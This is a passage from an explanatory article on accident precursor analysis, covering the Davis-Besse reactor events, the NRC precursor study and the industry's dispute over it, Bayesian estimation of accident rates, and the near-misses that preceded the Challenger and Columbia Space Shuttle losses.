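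### What happened to the warnings

A few people did notice the problem. On 1 November 1977, a Babcock & Wilcox employee named Kelly wrote an internal memo about the event, the same day the company sent its report to the plant's owner. According to Derivan, Kelly observed that the operator had stopped the injection without regard to the reactor's pressure, and recommended guidelines for operators. But Kelly asked only for colleagues' thoughts and did not explain that the level had risen because the reactor's water was boiling.

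A colleague named Walters replied nine days later that the operators had responded correctly given their training. Walters and the company's training department assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, which the Davis-Besse event had just shown to be false.

Official reports also left out the most important detail, that the operators had mistakenly stopped the injection pumps. Derivan recalls that the main author of the plant's report had been in the control room, had agreed with stopping the pumps and did not call it an error. The NRC's regional office objected to the omission. Yet the NRC's bulletin that December listed the event under valve malfunctions and did not mention that the operators had stopped the injection, although the same issue listed an event at another plant under operator error. The NRC judged that the Davis-Besse event had posed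 no threat to the public.

Davis-Besse gave its own staff about eight hours of training on the event. The President's Commission found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated, but that no utility received information calling attention to the correct operator actions before the accident at Three Mile Island. The missing relay was back in place within weeks. That could make a stuck valve less likely at Davis-Besse, but it could not help a crew at another plant whose valve stuck for a different reason.

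### A hole in the reactor lid

The water in the reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. By 2002 some of this water had leaked through cracked nozzles, the tubes through which the control-rod mechanisms pass into the reactor, and had corroded a hole in the surrounding steel lid. The hole was 4 by 5 inches across, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and 6 inches deep. It went through the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel liner on the inside.

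No initiating event had occurred, because the liner held and the reactor did not lose its coolant. The event was a degraded condition, and the NRC's score of 0.006 covers more than the lid. The analysts included three problems that people discovered on different dates:

- cracked nozzles and the corroded lid
- a sump that debris might clog
- high-pressure injection pumps that might deteriorate when they recirculated water from the sump

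If the lid had burst, the plant would first have injected water from a storage tank. Once the tank ran low, the pumps would have had to draw the spilled water from the sump at the bottom of the building and return it to the reactor. The sump and pumps were weakened barriers in the strict sense, since they act after a leak has begun. The lid comes earlier in the sequence, so its corrosion raises λ if the event tree starts with a loss of coolant, but if the tree starts with the cracked nozzle, the lid is the barrier that had nearly failed.

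Escaping steam had already created debris at the plant in 1977, when it tore a section of insulation about 10 feet high and 20 feet around from one of the steam generators, Babcock & Wilcox reported. Loose insulation can clog a sump.

### What a score of 0.006 depends on

The NRC's list gives the total and the conditions behind it, but not how much each condition contributed. A total of about 0.006 could come from a 6% chance that the lid would burst during the period and a 10% chance that the remaining barriers would then fail, or from chances of 2% and 30%. The result therefore depends heavily on the analysts' estimates of how strong the thin liner was and how likely the sump was to clog.

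The overlap between the faults also matters. Suppose a sound plant has a 0.001 chance of such a leak in the period and a 0.01 chance of core damage if the leak happens. These figures and the table's figures for the damaged plant are invented.

| Condition | Chance of a leak | Chance of core damage after a leak | Increase in core damage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded lid only | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00059 |
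| Weak sump and pumps only | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00009 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.00599 |

The faults' separate scores add up to 0.00068. Scoring the faults together gives nearly nine times as much, because the weak lid makes the plant more likely to need the weak sump. The NRC's inspection process normally assesses each of the operator's failings separately, so it can miss this effect.

How long the lid had been corroding is also uncertain. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC's inspection team found evidence of corrosion from at least 1998. According to the NRC, the plant's owner later commissioned an analysis from the consultancy Exponent, which concluded that the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The owner wanted the analysis for an arbitration with its insurer, where rapid corrosion would have been easier to excuse than years of neglect.

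A shorter period would normally lower a ΔCDP. But a hole that went through six inches of steel in weeks would have been growing quickly when the inspection found it, and the lid might soon have burst. An analysis therefore has to use the same account of how the hole grew to estimate both the duration and the chance of a burst.

Before the hole was discovered, plant staff considered nozzle leaks unlikely and expected other, older plants to have them first, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The NRC had also let the plant put off an inspection. In a November 2001 document quoted by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, the NRC acknowledged that the risk of continued operation could exceed its normal guidelines, but judged that it would not be "undue".

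### What each kind of search would miss

A count of initiating events alone would have missed the February 2002 event at Davis-Besse, even though its score was among the highest since the 1970s. Precursors without an initiating event are not unusual. For the decade to 2018, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 90 precursors that were degraded conditions and 48 that were initiating events. About a quarter of the degraded conditions had existed for at least ten years.

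Inspecting the barriers at Davis-Besse would have found some of the trouble in 1977. In December of that year, a test found both backup feedwater pumps out of action. One pump's governor, the device that controls its speed, was binding. A binding governor had also slowed a pump in September, after which the plant modified the governors and reported that they worked properly. The NRC scored the December discovery at 0.03, thirty times its score for the September event.

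But the most serious weakness in September was in the operators' response. The injection pumps started when the reactor needed them and ran until the operators mistakenly switched them off. Testing the pumps would not have revealed this problem, and testing the operators probably would not have either, because the exam rewarded the same mistake.

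## From single near-misses to an accident rate

A score such as the 0.001 for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse describes only one event. To estimate an accident rate, analysts can add up the scores of all the events in a period and divide by the exposure. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the first American precursor study, did this. Its estimate was far higher than earlier ones, and the nuclear industry disputed it.

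### Adding up the scores

Minarick and Kukielka, working under contract at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They studied 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors, 52 of which scored at least 1 in 1,000. In simplified form, their estimate of the accident rate was:

accident rate ≈ (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + … + CCDPₙ) / T

Here n is the number of initiating events and T is the exposure, which was 432 reactor-years.

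Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* why this should work. In principle, the expected number of accidents is a sum over every condition that could start one. Each term is the probability that the condition arises, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to core damage. Nobody can list every condition, so the analyst takes the ones that did arise and adds up their conditional probabilities of core damage.

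The formula can also be written as n/T, the observed frequency of initiating events, times their average score. The frequency estimates λ, and the average score estimates the chance that all the barriers fail. A hundred events with a score of 0.0001 together add as much to the rate as one event with a score of 0.01.

Degraded conditions do not belong in this sum. Minogue (1983) explains in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that including them would overstate the number of initiating events, because their scores account for events that might have happened but did not. Minogue directed the NRC research office that sponsored the study.

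Some initiating events were missing from the reports. Plants did not usually have to report a loss of normal feedwater, although some plants had more than one a year. The analysts therefore estimated the contribution of these events with an event tree and added it to the total.

Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 0.0017 and 0.0045 accidents per reactor-year, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Their chart shows the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate as about 0.00005, which is 34 to 90 times lower.

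Part of the gap arose because the 1975 figure was for a core melt, while the new one was for severe core damage, which is more common. According to Minogue, the utility Duke Power estimated that severe core damage was about ten times as common as a core melt. Adjusted for that difference, the new estimate was only three to nine times higher than the old one.

Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) point out a much simpler estimate in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. One accident, Three Mile Island, in 432 reactor-years gives a rate of about 0.0023 per reactor-year. (They worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka, but reviewed the study as a separate team.) But a single accident is consistent with true rates from roughly 0.0001 to 0.01. If the true rate of core damage had been 0.0005, ten times the 1975 figure for a melt, there would still have been a 19%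 chance of at least one accident in those 432 reactor-years.

### The industry's objection

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the study in 1982 and concluded that its estimate was about 30 times too high. Minogue lists both sides' figures together. The first three rows of the table are scores for single events, and the last three are accident rates per reactor-year.

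| | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Rate from all events | 0.0045 | 0.00076 |
| Rate without these three events | 0.0008 | 0.00012 |
| Rate from event trees, pressurized-water reactors only | 0.00067 | 0.00015 |

The two sides' rates differ by a factor of about four to seven in every comparison. Minogue thinks INPO got its figure of 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the other scores. The three largest events account for 84% of the study's upper estimate, so the dispute was mostly about how to score them.

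INPO gave Three Mile Island a score of 0.27 by spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience, including reactors outside the United States. Using more reactor-years is reasonable if the analyst also counts the events that occurred in them. But INPO did not look for precursors in the additional thousand or so reactor-years, so its numerator and denominator covered different periods and plants.

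The fire at Browns Ferry damaged electrical cables and disabled many of the plant's cooling systems. Analysts disagreed about how well the operators could have improvised. Minarick and Kukielka treated high-pressure cooling as certain to fail, while INPO gave it a 5% chance of failing. INPO also gave lower failure probabilities for two other functions needed to cool the core. Basin and colleagues agreed with INPO about high-pressure cooling, because the control-rod system's small pumps had been available throughout the fire and could have supplied enough water.

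The industry was right about some other details. The owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin complained that the study had misunderstood its cooling systems. Oak Ridge acknowledged the errors and said correcting them would lower one event's score from 0.018 to 0.00012.

INPO also objected to the failure probability for backup feedwater. Minarick and Kukielka had put it at 0.0011 per demand, while INPO put it at about 0.0002. The follow-up study by Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1984), used 0.00027, much closer to INPO's figure.

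### Plants that changed after the events

INPO also gave credit for repairs and improvements made after the events. For example, the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin had removed the strainers that clogged and stopped its backup feedwater pumps. In July 1982 Novak, an NRC official, told a licensing appeal board in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* that changes required by the NRC should reduce about 85% of the risk in the study. Novak added that the study did not represent the NRC's position on the probability of accidents.

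Minogue replied that the study had estimated the rate for 1969 to 1979 and had never claimed to predict the future. This answers the charge of error, but anyone deciding in 1982 whether reactors were safe enough would have wanted to know the current rate. Estimating that rate required giving the old failures less weight. Removing every failure that had been fixed would go too far, because repairs do not always work and plants also develop new faults.

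The later data suggest that safety improved. For 1980 and 1981, Cottrell and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.00016 per reactor-year, compared with a revised figure of 0.0023 for the earlier period. The number of precursors per reactor-year was about the same in both periods, but their scores were lower in the later one, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from better barriers.

Two years is a short period for such a comparison. A few large events had dominated the earlier total, and their absence from the later one could partly be luck. Minogue considered the eight highest-scoring precursors of 1980 and 1981 too few to establish a trend with much confidence. Wheatley and colleagues, who had decades more data, found that the American rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island.

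### Counting the same failure twice

INPO's more fundamental objection, according to Basin and colleagues, was that the study added actual failures to the probabilities of failure in events that had ended safely. This can count the same danger more than once, as in the warehouse example from the first section.

The warehouse has 200 fires a century. The sprinkler fails in 20 of them, and the fire brigade fails in one of those 20. Suppose an analyst scores every fire by the NRC's failure memory approach, which gives no credit for barriers that worked.

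| What happened | Number of fires | Score of each fire | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler controlled the fire | 180 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| Sprinkler failed, brigade controlled the fire | 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both failed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | 200 | | 2.85 |

The scores add up to 2.85 lost buildings, but the true expected number is one. Each row is close to a complete estimate of the same expected loss, so adding the rows nearly triples it. A third barrier would add almost one more lost building to the total.

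This happens because the analyst counts the sprinkler's failures twice. The sprinkler failed in 20 of 200 fires, so the analyst uses a failure probability of 1 in 10 to score the 180 fires it controlled. The same 20 failures also raise the scores of the fires in which they occurred.

Minarick and Kukielka's data overlapped in this way. They estimated the failure probability of backup feedwater from only eight events, including Three Mile Island, Rancho Seco and the December 1977 discovery at Davis-Besse. The feedwater failure at Three Mile Island therefore raised the scores of other events, and the accident itself also added 1 to the sum.

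The study acknowledged that its estimate could be up to three times too high for this reason. The NRC's reactor regulation office thought the error could be much larger. The office proposed dividing each event into observed and unobserved parts, and using probabilities only for the unobserved part.

In the warehouse, this works if the analyst divides every fire at the same point. Scoring all 200 fires from the moment they start gives 200 × 0.005 = 1. Scoring only the 20 fires in which the sprinkler failed, from the moment it failed, gives the same result, 20 × 0.05 = 1. It is a mistake to move the dividing point after seeing how far each fire got. Minogue notes a similar difficulty with the office's proposal, which is unbiased only if the analyst fixes the division in advance.

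Three Mile Island raises the same problem. Wheatley and colleagues argue that giving it a score of 1 overcounts, because the relief valve could have closed, so the same circumstances might not always have led to the accident. A score of 1 is right for an estimate that counts only actual accidents, but an analyst summing conditional probabilities should score the accident from the same starting point as the near-misses.

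Nobody settled how large the overcount was. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that none of the proposed alternatives was clearly right. Mohammad Modarres and colleagues at the University of Maryland, whose draft review Minogue summarises, found no systematic calculation errors, but they questioned whether the result could be compared with other risk studies before it had uncertainty ranges. Researchers later proposed several other ways to estimate accident rates from precursors, and *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) compared some of them by simulation.

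### Sequences that nobody counted

Double counting makes the estimate too high, but missing sequences can make it too low. The precursor study covered only events that plants had reported and that the screening had picked out. Its sum therefore left out any kind of accident that had not yet begun at any plant.

Conventional risk studies have a different gap because they leave out accident sequences that no analyst thought of. Minogue suggests that the Rancho Seco event, in which a loss of instruments led to overcooling of the reactor, may have belonged to a class of accident that earlier studies had not considered. Wheatley and colleagues cite a later finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

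The bottom row of the INPO table helps show what summing the scores adds. For that row, the analysts took the frequencies of initiating events and the failure probabilities of safety functions from the precursor data and put them into ordinary event trees. This gave 0.00067 per reactor-year for pressurized-water reactors, about one-seventh of the upper estimate for all reactors.

The event-tree calculation leaves out the combinations of failures that actually occurred. At Browns Ferry, one fire disabled several systems together, a combination that would have looked extremely unlikely if calculated from separate failure probabilities. Minogue believed that such linked failures explained much of the difference between precursor estimates and conventional risk studies. Double counting probably explains some of it too, so the true rate may have been between the two figures.

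Minogue considered the overall accident rate the least reliable result of the precursor program and the ranking of events the most reliable. An estimate becomes less certain the further it goes beyond the available observations. The program's analysts had seen many initiating events and some failures of safety systems, but only one accident.

### Updating λ and p separately

One way to avoid double counting is to use each observation to estimate only the quantity it concerns. The number of initiating events and the exposure help estimate λ, and the barriers' successes and failures help estimate p.

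Suppose that n initiating events occur in T years, and that the barriers fail in k of them. For simplicity, let p be the chance that all the barriers fail together. If events arrive at random at a constant rate and each has the same chance p, the probability of these observations is:

P(n, k) = [e^(−λT) (λT)ⁿ / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

λ appears only in the first bracket and p only in the second, so the likelihood factors into a term for each. If the analyst's prior beliefs about λ and p were also independent, the analyst can update each separately.

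The analyst first expresses those earlier beliefs as probability distributions, called priors. A gamma distribution is a convenient choice for a frequency, which can be any positive number. Gamma(a, b) represents roughly what one would know after seeing a events in b years, and its mean is a/b. A beta distribution suits a probability, which must be between 0 and 1. Beta(c, d) represents roughly what one would know after c failures and d successes, and its mean is c/(c + d).

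With these choices, updating only requires addition:

- gamma(a, b) becomes gamma(a + n, b + T)
- beta(c, d) becomes beta(c + k, d + n − k)

The analyst multiplies the new means of λ and p to get the expected accident rate. Each initiating event counts once towards λ, and its outcome counts once towards p.

For example, Cottrell and colleagues estimated how often one barrier, backup feedwater, fails. They counted 2.14 failures in about 7,862 demands, or a probability of 0.00027 per demand. The count is not a whole number because they gave less weight to failures that the crew could quickly repair. The failure at Three Mile Island counted as 0.12, and the one discovered at Davis-Besse in December 1977 counted as 0.34.

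Plant changes complicate this method too, because old data may describe equipment that no longer exists. In February 1983 an NRC advisory subcommittee heard that the failure estimates for 1980 and 1981 would be independent of those from the earlier study. Cottrell and colleagues instead pooled the failures from 1969 to 1981, which gave them more data for estimating rare failures but made recent improvements harder to see.

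### Whether a near-miss is good or bad news

A near-miss raises the estimate of λ because an initiating event occurred, and lowers the estimate of p because the barriers worked. The risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh asked whether this is good or bad news overall. The answer depends on which estimate was more uncertain beforehand.

Suppose the analyst's best estimates are λ = 0.1 a year and p = 0.1, so the expected accident rate is 0.010 a year. Both estimates are rough, with priors of gamma(1, 10) and beta(1, 9). Then one near-miss occurs in a year:

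- The mean of λ rises from 1/10 to 2/11, or about 0.18.
- The mean of p falls from 1/10 to 1/11, or about 0.091.
- The expected accident rate becomes 2/11 × 1/11 = 0.0165.

The near-miss raises the estimated accident rate here because it doubles the number of known events while exposure grows by only a tenth. The barriers' success is weaker evidence that the rate is low, since the analyst already expected them to work nine times out of ten.

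Now suppose the analyst knows λ much better and starts with gamma(100, 1000), equivalent to 100 events in 1,000 years. The mean is still 0.1, but one more event raises it only to 101/1001, or 0.1009. The estimate of p falls to 0.091 as before, so the expected accident rate falls to 0.0092. This time the near-miss is good news, because the barriers held and the event barely changed the estimate of λ.

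The table adds a third analyst, who knows p well but not λ, and compares the near-miss with the other possible outcomes that year. All three analysts start at 0.0100.

| What the analyst knew | After a year with no event | After one near-miss | After one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little about λ or p | 0.0091 | 0.0165 | 0.0331 |
| λ well, p poorly | 0.0100 | 0.0092 | 0.0183 |
| p well, λ poorly | 0.0091 | 0.0182 | 0.0183 |

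If an analyst already knows the rate of initiating events (λ) well, a near-miss should lower their estimate of the accident rate more than a quiet year would, because a quiet year does not test the barriers. But if they are unsure of λ and know the probability that the barriers fail (p) well, a near-miss should raise the estimate almost as much as an accident would. Either one shows that initiating events are more common than expected, and whether the barriers then held adds very little information.

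These two analysts are like the worker and the safety professional in Sandman's account of near-misses, and each can be reasoning correctly from what they already know.

A near-miss raises the expected accident rate until the analyst has about as much evidence on how often the hazard occurs (λ) as on how likely the barriers are to fail (p). Beyond that point, a near-miss lowers it. With a beta(1, 9) prior on p, which is equivalent to evidence from ten demands on the barriers, the change comes at about nine earlier events in 90 years.

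Reactor data can contain far more evidence about a barrier's failure probability, p, than about the hazard rate, λ. Cottrell and colleagues estimated that pressurized-water reactors lost outside power 0.028 times per reactor-year. That is about eight events over the 288 reactor-years in their data, compared with thousands of demands on backup feedwater. One more reactor-year with a loss of power would raise the estimate of λ by about 12%, while one more success for the pumps would hardly change their p. There is much less evidence about operators improvising in an emergency, so one more success could change the estimate of their p more.

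### When λ and p share a cause

The separate updates are correct only if learning about λ would not change the analyst's beliefs about p. That assumption fails if, for example, poor management both causes more initiating events and leaves the barriers in worse condition.

Suppose half of a fleet's plants have good managers, with λ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, and the other half have bad managers, with λ = 0.15 and p = 0.15. λ and p still average 0.1 each, but the average accident rate is 0.0125 rather than 0.010, because the plants with more initiating events also have weaker barriers.

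An inspector visits a plant without knowing whether its managers are good or bad, and learns that it had one near-miss in the past year. This raises the probability that the managers are bad from 50% to 71%, the expected accident rate from 0.0125 to 0.0167, and the expected value of p from 0.10 to 0.12, even though the barriers worked. Their success is slight evidence of good management, but the fact that they were needed outweighs this.

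If the inspector wrongly treated λ and p as independent, the estimate of p would fall slightly to 0.097 and the expected accident rate would be only 0.012. To avoid this error, the inspector can first update the probability that the managers are bad, then calculate the accident rate from λ and p for each kind of plant.

Differences between plants also affect what an industry average means. Minogue reports another NRC office's comment that the riskiest plants could dominate the study's figure, which would then describe those plants better than a typical one. In the invented fleet, plants with bad managers account for 90% of the expected accidents.

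An initiating event can also damage the barriers directly. The Browns Ferry fire both started the emergency and disabled equipment needed to deal with it. Routine tests of that equipment would have given a far lower p than applied during the fire. The solution is to treat such fires as a separate kind of initiating event, with its own λ and p, although this leaves much less data for estimating either.

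Reporting rules can create a false link between λ and p. If plants report an initiating event only when a barrier also fails, better barriers will lead to fewer reports and make λ appear to fall. Barrier successes will also be missing from the data, so p will look too high. Updating λ and p separately therefore requires a count of all initiating events, including those the first barrier stopped.

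## Space Shuttle damage that did not destroy the vehicle

To estimate λ and p separately, an analyst has to know what stopped each near-miss from becoming an accident. On the Space Shuttle this was often unclear. Hot gas damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on many flights before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in January 1986. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank on most flights before a piece broke a hole in Columbia's wing in January 2003. The earlier flights returned safely, but often not because of a barrier designed for the problem.

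### Burned seals in the boosters

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters made of steel segments. At the field joints, where crews connected segments at the launch site, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas inside and putty shielded the rings from the heat. Another pair of rings sealed the nozzle joint. The second ring in each pair was a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

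If the end state is the loss of the shuttle, hot gas reaching an O-ring is the initiating event and the two rings are the barriers. The commission's list of flights shows heat damage or other signs of heat on the rings for 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. NASA lost the boosters from one of the other ten at sea, so no one could inspect their rings.

The damage became more common over time, partly because of a safety check in which technicians pumped air into each finished joint to see whether the rings leaked. At low pressure, the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure. But the higher pressure left holes in the putty, which NASA and Thiokol knew about and accepted. These holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings at ignition. At the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damaged rings rose from 12% to 56% to 88% as the test pressure went from 50 to 100 to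 200 pounds per square inch. The check lowered p by finding bad seals, but it raised λ by giving the gas more ways through.

The second ring in the field joints was a doubtful barrier. A 1977 test showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart under pressure, which loosened their grip on the rings. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped treating the second ring as a full backup, because it might not seal once the pressure passed 40% of its expected maximum. Yet in February 1985 a top-level review accepted the damage from the previous flight partly because of "redundancy", meaning the second ring.

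On mission 51-B in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, and gas eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches. The second ring held and saved the flight. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but the calculation assumed that the first ring would seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball". NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, but the project manager then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

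### The missing denominator

Cold weather made the seals less reliable. The Challenger commission counted damage to field joints on all four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The link to cold appears only when the undamaged flights, nearly all of them warm, are included.

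Cold also weakened both barriers at once. In a Thiokol bench test, an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the moving metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol thought the second ring would seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. The two rings were made of the same rubber and sat in the same joint at the same temperature, so they were vulnerable to common-cause failure. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight.

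### Feynman's objection to the safety factor

Officials defended flying with damaged seals by claiming a safety factor of three. On an earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius, while in an experiment a ring did not fail until it was cut one full radius deep. The physicist Richard Feynman objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that this misused the term "safety factor".

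Feynman compared the Shuttle's O-rings to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flawed steel. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design called for no cracks. The Shuttle's design likewise called for no erosion of the O-rings, so a partly burned ring showed that the design had failed, and the ring's survival was not evidence of a safety margin.

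The cutting experiment still helped estimate the chance that a ring would leak if gas eroded it to a given depth. Estimating p also requires the chance that gas will erode the ring that deep, and for that, officials relied on a formula fitted to data. Feynman pointed out that some of the data lay at twice the fitted curve and some at half of it. According to the commission, flight reviews had compared a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches with a laboratory ring that sealed after losing 0.095 inches. This margin of about 5% gave little assurance because the formula could be wrong by a factor of two.

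Engineers could have estimated how often deeper erosion would occur if the process had been stable and they had taken many measurements. But the damage varied between joints and flights for reasons nobody fully understood, and launch conditions varied too.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. A run of 24 flights without a loss did little to settle this, since it had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. It favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. The burned seals were much stronger evidence, and they favoured the engineers, because such frequent trouble in a critical part would be surprising in a vehicle that fails once in 100,000 flights.

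### Foam from the fuel tank

The shuttle's original specifications required that the external fuel tank shed no dangerous debris. Like the rule against petrol in the warehouse, this requirement was meant to prevent initiating events and offered no protection once foam had come off. The specifications required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot, so the shuttle had no barrier designed to protect the wing from a large piece of foam.

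The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts visible foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front attachment between the tank and the orbiter. The ramp lost foam on at least seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures (about one in ten), the seventh of which was Columbia's final flight.

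Even this count depended on camera coverage. The board concluded that coverage probably explained why five of the seven losses were on flights by Columbia, which might otherwise suggest a fault in that vehicle. Columbia had pictures of the ramp from 26 of its 28 missions, while Discovery had them from only 14 of 30. Coverage does explain much of the pattern. If losses were equally likely on every flight, the chance that Columbia would have at least five of the seven is about 1 in 100 counting all flights, and about 1 in 20 counting only photographed flights.

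The six earlier losses had different effects. In June 1992 a piece about 26 by 10 inches came off, and inspectors later found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece hit the ring that attaches a booster to the tank and left a dent about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep. Managers chose not to classify the October loss as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required someone to resolve it or show that it was safe before the next launch. Instead, they asked for a study of the cause, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return. CBS News reported that NASA cleared the next tank to fly with "no new concerns and no added risk".

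At the time, NASA had noticed only four of the six earlier losses of ramp foam. Four harmless outcomes are very weak evidence that such losses are safe. Even if each loss had a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of four harmless losses in a row would be 1 in 16.

Managers may have felt they had far more experience than this. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, or about 16,000 over the life of the program, and the board attributed most of them to foam. Those hits were good evidence that ordinary debris was survivable, but they were little evidence about a piece the size of a briefcase, which needed separate estimates of λ and p.

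### Three reasons for a harmless outcome

The analyst has to decide why a near-miss was harmless before using it to improve an estimate. There are three possible reasons, and more than one can apply to the same event.

| Why the outcome was harmless | Shuttle example | How it enters the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier worked as designed | The second O-ring on mission 51-B | One success for that barrier, in that kind of joint |
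| Something undesigned helped | Wing panels stronger than specified | A probability based on tests, with wide uncertainty until someone has done them |
| Conditions were mild | Warm weather, or foam that missed the wing | The chance of those conditions next time, with no credit to any barrier |

On mission 51-B, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed once and the second ring sealed once. It would have been a mistake to treat that success as evidence about field joints, where the metal bent apart and the second ring was less likely to seal.

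Equipment can protect against a hazard it was not designed for. According to the Columbia board's findings, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, tests showed that the panels on the front of the wing resisted impacts far better than the specifications required, which may have protected some earlier flights. But nobody had designed the panels to stop large pieces of foam, so their strength against foam was unknown until someone tested it. The board also concluded that foam had critically damaged Columbia's wing. The small control-rod pumps that could have cooled the core during the 1975 Browns Ferry fire were a similar case. An analyst can credit such protection once there is evidence of how often it would be available and sufficient.

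Mild conditions belong in the event tree as a fork with a probability on each branch. Suppose that ramp foam comes off on 1 flight in 10, that 1 piece in 5 hits the wing, and that 1 hit in 4 makes a fatal hole. Only the first figure is close to the shuttle's record; the other two are invented. The accident frequency is then:

1/10 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.005 per flight

Each loss of foam scores 1 in 20, the chance that it destroys the shuttle. That score stays the same even if the foam misses, as in the NRC's failure memory approach, because treating the miss as certain would reduce the score to zero. The miss slightly lowers the estimate that 1 piece in 5 hits the wing, but it doesn't change the estimate that 1 hit in 4 destroys the shuttle, because nothing struck the wing.

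An analyst could average over the weather to estimate the risk of a typical launch, but when a launch is known in advance to fall on a freezing morning, only the risk in cold weather matters. The average of seven damaged flights in 24 would then be badly misleading. There was no flight record at 31°F, so the estimate had to rest on the bench tests and on engineers' judgement.

### How safe landings changed the standard

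The Challenger commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they had got away with it before. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a similar change in how NASA viewed foam, which engineers at first considered dangerous but managers came to regard as a maintenance problem.

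In experiments that included NASA employees, Dillon and Tinsley found that people tend to treat a near-miss like a success, which fits this history. The experiments suggest the shuttle managers' reaction was ordinary, but they do not prove that this reaction caused either accident. Managers were also under pressure to keep to schedule. *The fair reward problem*, by Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), adds that rewarding people for lucky outcomes encourages gambling.

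The later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin suggests that the wording mattered too. "A safety factor of three" makes a burned seal sound like a disaster that the design prevented, while Boisjoly's "jump ball" makes the same kind of damage sound like a disaster that nearly happened. NASA and Thiokol had both phrases available before Challenger's last flight, and the reassuring one described the evidence less well.

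### How NASA grades anomalies

In 2007, NASA began developing a formal method for catching such warnings. It used the NRC's precursor program as a starting point and published the result as the *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (NASA, 2011). The NRC mostly scores failures against a detailed plant model, whereas NASA's method is to start from anomalies, meaning any unexpected behaviour, and look for dangers that existing risk models may have missed or underrated.

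Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe three trials on shuttle anomalies between 2007 and 2009. The basic steps were:

1. Screen out anomalies that clearly do not matter.
2. Identify the physical mechanism behind each remaining anomaly.
3. Ask whether the same mechanism could act in another place or more severely.
4. Grade the original anomaly and its worse variants.

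The method accounts for luck in its third step, which NASA calls generalization. A group of specialists considers what would have happened if circumstances had been slightly different. For mission 51-B, the obvious variant is the first ring failing to seal in a field joint, the case Boisjoly raised. For the foam that hit the booster ring in October 2002, the obvious variant is the same piece hitting the wing.

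The grade has two parts. The failure condition index rates how likely the mechanism is to produce a specified serious failure, such as a leak past both O-rings. The conditional consequence index rates how likely that failure is to lead to a severe outcome, such as the loss of the crew. The group also rates the quality of its evidence. Depending on the results, it can drop the anomaly, keep watching for it or send it for detailed risk modelling.

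Together the two indices serve roughly the same purpose as a CCDP, but they use words and categories instead of a calculated probability. Both are conditional on the mechanism being present, so they don't measure how often it appears. NASA tracks that separately through trends in recurring anomalies.

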